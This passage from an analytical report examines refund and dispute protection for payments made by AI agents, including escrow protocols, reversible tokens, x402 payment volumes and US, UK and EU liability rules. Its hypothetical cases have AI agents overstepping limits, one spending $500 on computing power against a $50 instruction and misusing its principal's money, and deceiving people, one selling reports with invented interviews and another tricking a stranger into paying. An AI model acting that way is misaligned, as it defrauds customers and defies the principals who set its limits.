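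Somebody also has to say that the seller has delivered. The protocol varies this with the type of purchase:

| Purchase | What releases the money | Time to challenge the release |
|---|---|---|
| Digital assets whose transfer a blockchain can verify | The blockchain record | None |
| Travel, shipped goods and confirmed appointments | A receipt signed by the software that connects the operator to the seller's system | About 24 hours |
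| On-site services and custom orders | The seller's own signed statement | About 72 hours |
| Freelance work | The buyer's acceptance, or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling |

The receipt in the second row shows that the connecting software reported a booking at a certain time, and nobody can alter the receipt later. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove the hotel made the booking, although the buyer can check the receipt with the hotel.

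*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes requiring stronger evidence. In its "verify-then-pay" design, an escrow contract pays an agent only after checking proof that it carried out the task. The proof might come from secure hardware or a cryptographic record of a visit to a website. That could show that an agent had placed an order, but proving that a report was any good would be much harder.

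### A $200 hotel room

Suppose an agent uses the Agentic Settlement Protocol at noon to book a $200 room for a stay 20 days later. The hotel's system reserves the room until 12:30 and quotes the price. The agent signs, and the $200 moves from its principal's wallet into escrow. When the hotel confirms, the operator captures the payment.

A sample seller entry in the protocol's specification has a 1.5% fee, a 5% reserve and a payout delay of seven days. On a $200 hotel booking, $3 goes to fees, $10 goes into the reserve, and the hotel can withdraw the other $187 on day 7, almost two weeks before the guest arrives.

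The protocol also allows a service business to release the money on completion instead. If the hotel accepted that arrangement, the results would differ:

| What happens | Money released when the hotel confirms | Money released after the stay |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel never confirms | The buyer can reclaim $200 at 12:29 | The buyer gets $200 back when the hold expires, or sooner |
| The hotel provides the room | It can withdraw $187 on day 7 | It waits until at least day 21 |
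| The hotel confirms, then turns the guest away on day 20 | The guest needs a refund from money already released | The buyer gets $200 back, unless the hotel falsely reports a stay and nobody challenges it within about 72 hours |
| On day 60, the guest learns that the hotel charged for a better room than it provided | The refund window has closed | The refund window has closed |

The third row shows how much the timing of release matters. If the money went to the hotel at confirmation, the 24-hour period for challenging the booking ended on day 1. The protocol would still allow a refund until at least day 30, but the hotel's booking system calculates the amount. An honest hotel would presumably report $200. However, the design assumes that sellers' systems report accurately, so a dishonest hotel could report zero.

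The operator, rather than the hotel, might fund most of a full refund. The contract takes refunds first from the seller's balance, then from the seller's reserve and any delayed payouts, and finally from the operator's pool. If the hotel had withdrawn its $187 and had no other bookings, the reserve would supply $10 and the operator $190. The guest's principal would get everything back, the hotel would keep $187, and the operator would try to recover its loss from the hotel's future bookings. To limit such losses, the operator stops accepting new bookings for a seller whose possible refunds exceed a set cap.

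In the last row, the guest would have to ask the hotel for the money or sue. Consumer law may still require a refund, but the protocol no longer helps the guest collect it. If the agent had paid by Visa card, the dispute window would still have been open.

### Tokens that stay reversible after they arrive

Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022) proposed the closest blockchain equivalent of a chargeback in *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, which describes reversible versions of the most widely used token standards on Ethereum. The payee receives the tokens immediately, but for about four days the payer can ask a panel of judges to take them back.

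Suppose the deceived stranger pays the agent $500 in reversible tokens and discovers the lie the next morning:

1. The stranger submits a freeze request with evidence and a deposit.
2. A randomly chosen panel, perhaps 12 judges, takes a day or two to decide whether to freeze the tokens.
3. If the judges approve, the contract blocks the disputed amount, and both sides present evidence in a trial that may last weeks or months.
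4. The judges then either return the tokens to the stranger or release them to the agent.

A refund contract can reach further than a chargeback because, if the agent has already spent some of the tokens, the contract can freeze the missing amount in the accounts of later recipients. Wang and colleagues prove that their method freezes exactly the disputed total if nobody has redeemed any of the tokens and no earlier freeze applies.

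An honest recipient could therefore lose money because of somebody else's fraud. Wang and colleagues expect exchanges to protect themselves by refusing to swap ordinary tokens for reversible ones until the four days have passed. Other sellers could also wait. An agent that received $500 on Monday might then be unable to rent computing power with it until Friday. Unlike a chargeback alone, that delay would limit a fast-spending agent even if the payer never complained.

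The cost of paying judges would be a problem for small claims. Wang and colleagues suggest paying them from the deposit but don't set a rate. If each of 12 judges received $10 for the freeze decision and $10 for the final one, judging a $500 claim would cost $240.

They require evidence because an earlier design let the sender recall a payment at any time within 30 days. A customer could receive a service and take the money back on day 28, much as a SEPA direct debit allows.

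Circle adapted the Stanford idea in *A Configurable and Programmable Wrapper Mechanism for Recovering ERC-20 Tokens* (2023). In this design, users lock up ordinary tokens in exchange for an equal number of "wrapped" ones, which the sender can recover for a period such as 24 hours after a transfer. The payee can convert them back into ordinary tokens only when that period ends. Circle has conceded that many blockchain financial services may not accept wrapped tokens, since they do not expect anyone to revoke a deposit.

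### Before and after the payee has the money

The four designs give the payee control at different times, and this largely determines what a complaint can achieve:

| Design | Who holds the money first | Who decides a dispute | When the payee can use the money | What a later complaint can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund Protocol | The contract | The arbiter | After the lockup, or earlier if the arbiter agrees | The seller's balance in the contract, or the arbiter's own money |
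| Commerce Payments Protocol | The contract | The operator | After capture | Money that the seller or operator agrees to return |
| Agentic Settlement Protocol | The contract | An arbiter during the challenge period, then the seller's refund rules | After capture and any payout delay | The seller's balance and reserve, then the operator's pool |
| ERC-20R | The payee | A panel of judges | Immediately, if others will accept the tokens | The tokens themselves, for about four days |

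Escrow holds a payment before the payee receives it, so a refund before release returns the full amount. Until release, this makes it a stronger protection than a chargeback, which applies after the payee has been paid. Brazil's Pix returns, which depended on what was left in the recipient's account, recovered far less.

Escrow gives buyers very little protection once the money is released. The customer who bought the report with the invented interviews would probably have accepted the file on the first day, and the contract would have paid the agent. A 30-day refund window would have closed before the customer discovered the fraud three months later. A 120-day escrow would have covered the complaint, but honest sellers would also have had to wait 120 days for their money.

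Escrow would help even less in the diversion, because the cloud company delivers and the contract would release the principal's $500 as intended. Escrow would delay payment to an agent that earns money honestly, but would not otherwise limit the agent.

### Whether buyers can insist

Most of these protections are optional. kkonrad's blog post *No one is touching ERC-20* points out that Circle's refund tools are built on top of ordinary transfers and don't change them. A seller that means to keep the money can therefore ask for an ordinary USDC payment. Some honest sellers will do the same to avoid chargebacks. An older Coinbase help page, *Payments on the merchant dashboard*, advertises this benefit to sellers.

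The designers can reasonably reply that withholding money from a dishonest seller is better than chasing it later, and that a buyer can refuse to pay without escrow. The Agentic Settlement Protocol makes that refusal easy to automate. A seller's x402 price message lists escrow as one way to pay, and the signed offer states the deadlines and the conditions for releasing the money. A principal could tell its agent to use escrow for every purchase above, say, $50. The agent would then reject any such purchase that didn't offer escrow, without judging whether the seller was honest. A marketplace could impose the same rule on all its sellers.

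Insisting on escrow should work well for ordinary purchases, where the buyer can find another seller. It works poorly against deception, because a stranger who believes the story may see no need for escrow. There might also be no delivery to check, as with a request for help with a medical bill. An agent that is misusing its principal's money has no reason to insist on protection for the principal, so the wallet would have to require it.

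Little evidence exists so far on how often buyers use these protections. The Commerce Payments Protocol has the clearest route to wide use, because Shopify says it powers a USDC payment option that is rolling out to millions of stores. Fortune reported that the option would start with a select group in June 2025 and expand gradually across the United States and Europe. Neither source gives figures for payments, disputes or refunds.

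The other designs are less developed. Mohammadkhani and colleagues have not yet measured a working version of their protocol and plan to start on a test network. Wang and colleagues built a prototype. Request Network, another payments provider, describes its version of escrow with authorisation and capture as a preview that some accounts may not have. Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service, has also offered escrow, but kkonrad considers it a brilliant proof of concept that largely failed as a business.

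PYMNTS's *Getting Money Back Could Be Stablecoins’ Next Big Selling Point* (October 2026) still listed recoverability as something that blockchains can't guarantee and that banks and financial technology companies might sell. Until buyers or marketplaces routinely demand escrow, an agent that refuses it probably won't lose many sales.

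## Which payments agents use, and who bears a disputed loss

An ordinary x402 payment is final and comes without escrow, so the growth of x402 roughly shows how far agents have moved to final payment. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analysis company Chainalysis for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. By the third quarter of 2026, agents and other software had made over 138 million x402 payments on Base, up from a total of roughly 1,500 a little over a year earlier.

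*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) counts 198.9 million x402 payments, worth $52.7 million in total, on Base and two other blockchains since May 2025. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026). At that rate, Visa handles 198.9 million payments in a little over six hours.

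### How large x402 payments are

Three other measurements cover different periods and blockchains. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both study Base. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which draws on research with the data company Artemis, excludes payments that Artemis identified as tests or self-dealing.

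| Source | Period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Hodge | May 2025 to about September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days, collected on August 3, 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,049 | 5 cents |

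Most x402 payments are tiny, and a small number of larger ones account for most of the money. Chainalysis found that more than 87% of payments on Base were below 10 cents. But payments above $1 made up about 95% of the value by early 2026, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give 14 cents. The typical payment could still be a fraction of a cent, because a few large payments can raise the average a lot.

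Some published figures are much higher. Forkast gives 75.41 million payments worth $24.24 million for one 30-day period in mid-2026. That is hard to believe because it is almost half of everything Hodge counted in well over a year. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* puts the value for May 2026 at $1.19 million, down about 77% from a peak in November 2025.

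The highest figure comes from *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) by the data company Bitquery, which counts every payment made with the kind of signature that x402 uses. Bitquery explains that almost nine-tenths of the money passed through one contract for transferring USDC between blockchains and had nothing to do with agents.

### Payments that never left their owner

Anyone with two wallets can inflate the number of x402 payments by sending the same dollar back and forth thousands of times. This costs them almost nothing because the facilitator usually pays the network fee. The fees are also small. Ling and colleagues estimate that they came to about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments in their study, or a quarter of a cent each.

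To find such payments, Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went. They classified 21% of the payments as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, and these might also be artificial or might be a company's internal bookkeeping. Only 15% reached someone outside any group the researchers could identify.

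The fictitious payments made up 54% of the value, which leaves at most $20.3 million of real commerce. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a named service in Coinbase's catalogue, and the true figure lies between these two amounts.

Hodge used a different method, removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half of the $52.7 million remained. Hodge estimated that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remainder, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million, came from AI agents. Both estimates exclude wallets that always pay the same price, assuming they are simple scripts. Hodge concedes that this could exclude a real agent that buys the same service every day. The low estimate counts only wallets that also showed an agent-like payment pattern for months and either appeared in a public registry of agents or paid more than one seller.

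Bitquery describes a wallet on Base that paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days, roughly 0.7 cents each time. That wallet and a group of wallets trading one-cent payments on Polygon made 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. Excluding these wallets leaves about 2.2 million payments a month.

People who pay themselves have no use for a chargeback, so artificial payments are not evidence that buyers have accepted losing their dispute rights. They do show that a payment system without those rights works technically, at a volume that would be very expensive on cards.

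Most sellers on x402 also disappear quickly. Bitquery found that of the 80,642 sellers paid on Base in July 2026, fewer than 6% were paid again in August, although 97% of the busiest sellers were. A buyer who noticed a problem after a month would often find that the seller had abandoned its address. A buyer who had paid by card would usually still have three months to dispute the payment, and the acquirer would be liable even if the seller had closed.

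### What agents buy with cards

Card companies disclose much less about purchases by agents. Visa has nearly 50 live AI partners but does not publish how many transactions they produce. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October 2026 that agentic commerce "remains very small" compared with the rest of Visa's business, according to Hobart-Williams.

The best available estimate, from research that Mastercard cited in July, is that agents account for 0.4% of worldwide e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. This implies that the average agent purchase is half the size of the average online purchase. Worldwide e-commerce is worth at least $5 trillion a year, and 0.2% of that would be $10 billion, about 190 times the value of all the x402 payments that Hodge counted.

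This comparison is rough because a purchase may count as "agent-mediated" if an AI found the product and a person paid for it, and because not every online purchase uses a card. But x402 would be the larger market only if the estimate were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

OpenAI withdrew a pilot that let people buy products inside its chatbot, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Participants at the roundtable, which the law firm sponsored, questioned whether x402's early volume came from real demand or from rewards for using it.

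Visa distinguishes purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, from payments between programs, such as a fraction of a cent for data. The purchases resemble ordinary online shopping and work well with cards. Card fees make the payments between programs uneconomic unless someone batches them. Visa has an interest in keeping the larger purchases on cards, but the difference in payment size supports the distinction.

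### A stablecoin checkout with very few refunds

The clearest sign that final payment is spreading to larger purchases comes from the Commerce Payments Protocol, the escrow system that Coinbase and Shopify launched. Bitquery counted about 169,000 payments through it on Base in August 2026, worth $7.0 million. The average was $41, which looks like ordinary shopping, and most of the buyers were probably people. The total is about 11 times what Jin and colleagues counted for x402 on Base over 30 days.

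Sellers or operators refunded 70 of the payments, or about 4 in 10,000. Bitquery concludes that buyers are keeping what they bought. That may be true, but the figures may miss dissatisfied buyers, because a buyer using this protocol cannot force a refund once the operator has released the money.

Visa's 106 million disputes in 2025 also come to about 4 for every 10,000 transactions, but the similarity is misleading because card disputes are in addition to the refunds that sellers give voluntarily. Shops that accept returns normally refund far more than 4 sales in 10,000. The low refund rate might reflect the kind of goods on sale, or buyers who have learned not to ask for refunds.

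### When an agent spends more than its principal allowed

Suppose a principal gives an agent access to an account and tells it to spend no more than $50 on data. The agent instead rents $500 of computing power from an honest cloud company. In the United States, the principal's chance of getting the money back depends on how the agent paid.

| Payment | Legal test | Who probably bears the $500 |
|---|---|---|
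| Debit card or consumer bank transfer | Whether the consumer gave the agent access | The principal |
| Credit card | Whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The principal, if the agent seemed to have authority |
| Wire | Whether the bank followed an agreed security procedure | The principal |
| Stablecoins from the principal's own wallet | None that a bank has to apply | The principal |

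Regulation E governs the first row. Goodwin explains that a transfer counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even when the agent does something the consumer never intended. The main exception is when the consumer has told the bank that the agent no longer has permission. The bank should then bear the loss from any later payment the agent makes. This protects the consumer only if they notice the problem before the agent spends the money.

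The rule is harder to apply if an outsider hijacks the agent. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtains the consumer's credentials by fraud, but a hijacker may never see them, because the agent already has them and follows a false instruction. The regulation also refers to transfers by another "person", and an AI agent is not one. A court could treat the agent as a tool of the principal, the hijacker or the company that runs it.

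Regulation Z is more favourable to credit-card customers. The principal owes at most $50 if the agent had no authority at all. But this limit does not apply if the agent had apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own conduct would lead a reasonable seller to think the agent had permission. A cloud company has good reason to think this when an agent using its principal's account supplies a valid card number. According to Goodwin, the standard is arguably broad enough to cover an agent that exceeds its actual authority.

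A principal who loses that argument can still dispute a credit-card purchase if the seller didn't deliver what it agreed to. If the cloud company took the $500 and provided nothing, the agent's disobedience would be irrelevant. Goodwin warns that a customer who simply dislikes what the agent chose has an incentive to describe the purchase as undelivered or unaccepted, and in practice the seller bears the loss.

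Businesses have the least protection. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure for wires and other commercial payments, and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honour a payment even if nobody authorised it. A company that lets an agent operate that procedure loses most of its grounds for disputing a payment.

The principal can instead claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin calls this the unsettled part of the law. In its example, an agent books a flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags, a connection most people would consider useless. If the traveller wins, the agent's provider pays and the airline keeps the fare.

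### The UK and the European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to show more than the use of the right card or password. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

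The bank therefore bears a heavier burden of proof than it does under Regulation E as Goodwin describes it. But a payer who gives passwords to an agent may have broken the duty to keep them safe, and a grossly negligent payer can lose the refund.

Someone at the Clifford Chance roundtable described a consumer who sets a £200 limit and an agent that finds the product for £202. If the consumer set the limit with the bank, the bank should decline the payment. If the consumer only typed it into a chat with the agent, the bank sees an ordinary payment and has no reason to stop it. The dispute is then between the consumer and the agent's provider.

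Both sets of rules also give a payer eight weeks to reclaim an authorised card payment if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the amount was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. The rule suits car hire and hotel bills. A principal who told an agent to "book somewhere near the conference" might try to use it to reclaim the price of a very expensive hotel. The hotel's side would reply that the agent knew the exact price when it paid, and a court would have to decide whether the agent's knowledge counts as the principal's.

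Neither set of rules was written with AI agents in mind. According to the notes of the roundtable, published in July 2026, no recognised legal framework yet exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. According to Clifford Chance, the UK Treasury has signalled that its modernised payments rules will address AI agents, and participants also expected guidance from the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority.

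### Signed records of what the customer wanted

Card companies have responded mainly by collecting better evidence. Visa requires companies that offer agentic payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records of each transaction, according to Goodwin. Mastercard uses a system called Verifiable Intent to tie an agent's purchase to the consumer's authorisation, and expects this to make disputes faster to resolve.

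Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows how such evidence can work. Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe its three signed records, called mandates. If a customer asks an agent to buy a report based on at least 40 interviews for no more than $500, the intent mandate records the request and the limit. The cart mandate records the report the agent selected, and the payment mandate records the charge.

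These records would affect later complaints in different ways:

| What happened | The customer's complaint | Likely effect of the signed records |
|---|---|---|
| The report is good and the customer ordered it | "I never authorised this" | The honest seller keeps the $500 |
| A thief used the card | "I never authorised this" | The seller has no valid record from the customer, so the customer still wins |
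| The agent chose the wrong report from an honest seller | "I never authorised this" | The seller keeps the $500, and the customer has to claim against the agent's provider |
| The seller invented the interviews | "I never authorised this" | The dishonest seller defeats the complaint |
| The seller invented the interviews | "The seller lied about the report" | The customer can still win, and the records may prove what the seller promised |

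The first row benefits honest sellers that suffer friendly fraud, but the fourth is a drawback because a cheated customer can lose if they or the card issuer chooses the wrong complaint.

Suppose a dishonest agent sells 100 invented reports for $500 each, and 40 customers dispute the payment. Fraud complaints made up 41% of Mastercard's chargebacks in 2024. At that rate, about 16 of the 40 customers would deny having authorised the payment. The agent could use signed records to defeat those 16 complaints and keep $8,000 that it might otherwise have lost. The customers could complain again that the seller misrepresented the report, but that complaint has stricter conditions.

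Signed records can also prevent losses. If the intent mandate limits the agent to buying reports that cost up to $500, the provider can refuse a payment to a cloud company before it happens. In the diversion, refusing the payment is more useful than any dispute afterwards. A vague mandate would permit the payment and also weaken the principal's dispute, since it would prove that the principal had allowed it.

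The records are not conclusive either. Mohammadkhani and colleagues cite research showing that someone can reuse an AP2 mandate, or apply it in the wrong context, unless the software ties it to the session that produced it. If a card network treated every valid signature as final proof, the customer would bear the loss from such misuse.

None of the dispute codes covers an agent that misunderstood its instructions, but American Express offers cardholders cover for some agent mistakes. If it pays these claims from its own funds, the cardholder is protected and the seller keeps the money. That is fair when an agent books the wrong flight from an honest airline, but a dishonest selling agent would also keep the money.

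### What a customer who pays in stablecoins can claim

A customer who pays $500 in USDC for the invented report still has a legal claim against the seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation. But the customer usually has no bank with a duty to investigate and return the money.

In the United States, Regulation Z applies to credit, so it does not cover a payment from a stablecoin balance. Regulation E applies to consumer accounts at financial institutions. If the customer holds the key to the wallet, there is no institution to receive the complaint. If a company holds the key, it is less clear whether Regulation E applies. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed an interpretation that would have extended Regulation E to some stablecoin accounts, but it withdrew the proposal in May.

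Even that interpretation would have helped mainly with theft and processing errors. The customer in this example authorised the payment and sent the right amount to the right seller, which is not an error under Regulation E. The GENIUS Act protects holders' ability to redeem stablecoins for dollars and gives them priority if the issuer fails, but it creates no process for disputing a purchase.

European customers face a similar gap, with a few exceptions. The EU's rules on crypto-assets let holders of euro or dollar stablecoins redeem them at face value. In 2025 the European Banking Authority advised national regulators to treat some stablecoin transfers by custodians as payment services, which could entitle customers to refunds for unauthorised transfers.

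EU consumers can often cancel an online purchase within 14 days, however they paid. But a buyer of a digital report can lose that right by agreeing to an immediate download, and a refund still depends on the seller paying it. The UK's reimbursement rules for deceived consumers cover Faster Payments, so they would not cover someone deceived into sending stablecoins.

The practical difference is therefore larger than the legal one. An honest company that owes a refund on a stablecoin sale can be sued and will probably pay, but a dishonest agent that has its own key and no identifiable principal probably won't pay.

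### Stablecoins behind an ordinary card

A card payment can involve stablecoins without the cardholder losing any of these rights. In December 2025, Visa announced that two US banks, Cross River Bank and Lead Bank, had begun using the stablecoin USDC to pay what they owe its network. The cardholder still has a card agreement, the seller still has an acquirer, and the network's dispute rules still apply.

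If the customer disputes $500 six weeks later, nobody has to reverse the USDC transfer, because the chargeback is a new item in a later settlement. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable described growing interest in such "stablecoin sandwiches", in which institutions use stablecoins between themselves and customers never handle them.

Cards linked to cryptocurrency let the holder pay from a crypto balance wherever the card is accepted. Visa's *Crypto card activity rebounds, expands globally* reports that monthly spending on such cards reached about nine times its January 2021 level by the end of 2025. Because these purchases run over the card network, stablecoin use can grow without any loss of chargeback rights, and its growth alone is weak evidence that final payment is displacing reversible payment.

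### Replacing cards or adding to them

Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, believes "cards will prevail" in agentic commerce, according to EMARKETER's *Mastercard’s Q2 2026 results outperform* (2026). Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Grigera Naón that payments through x402 were likely to grow exponentially. Mastercard earns its money from cards and Chainalysis sells blockchain analysis, so the sizes of actual payments are better evidence than either forecast.

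Those sizes fit the view that final payments are mostly used for purchases that were never made by card. A one-cent x402 payment usually replaces a free service, a subscription or no purchase at all, and the buyer gives up a right to dispute the charge that would rarely have been worth using. The larger purchases that agents make for people seem to be mostly on cards, though card companies disclose little data.

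There is some evidence for displacement, but it is thinner. Most of the value on x402 is in payments above $1, and the $7.0 million that went through the Commerce Payments Protocol in August was for purchases that a card could easily have handled. If agents began to make many purchases of that size in stablecoins without an enforceable refund, they would be giving up important protection. Bitquery's figures cannot show whether this has started, because a blockchain does not record whether a person or an agent approved the payment.

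Market share is also a poor guide to how much a single agent can take in. An agent that sells reports for $500 each would receive $10,000 a month that no card network can reverse if 20 customers a month paid in USDC. It could find that many even if 99.9% of commerce stayed on cards.

The agent may also spend quickly. According to Chainalysis, the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first outgoing payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Tether took about twice as long, 37 minutes, to make its first freeze after the Binance theft. Most of these first payments were probably only a few cents, so a freeze at that point would still have caught nearly all the money.
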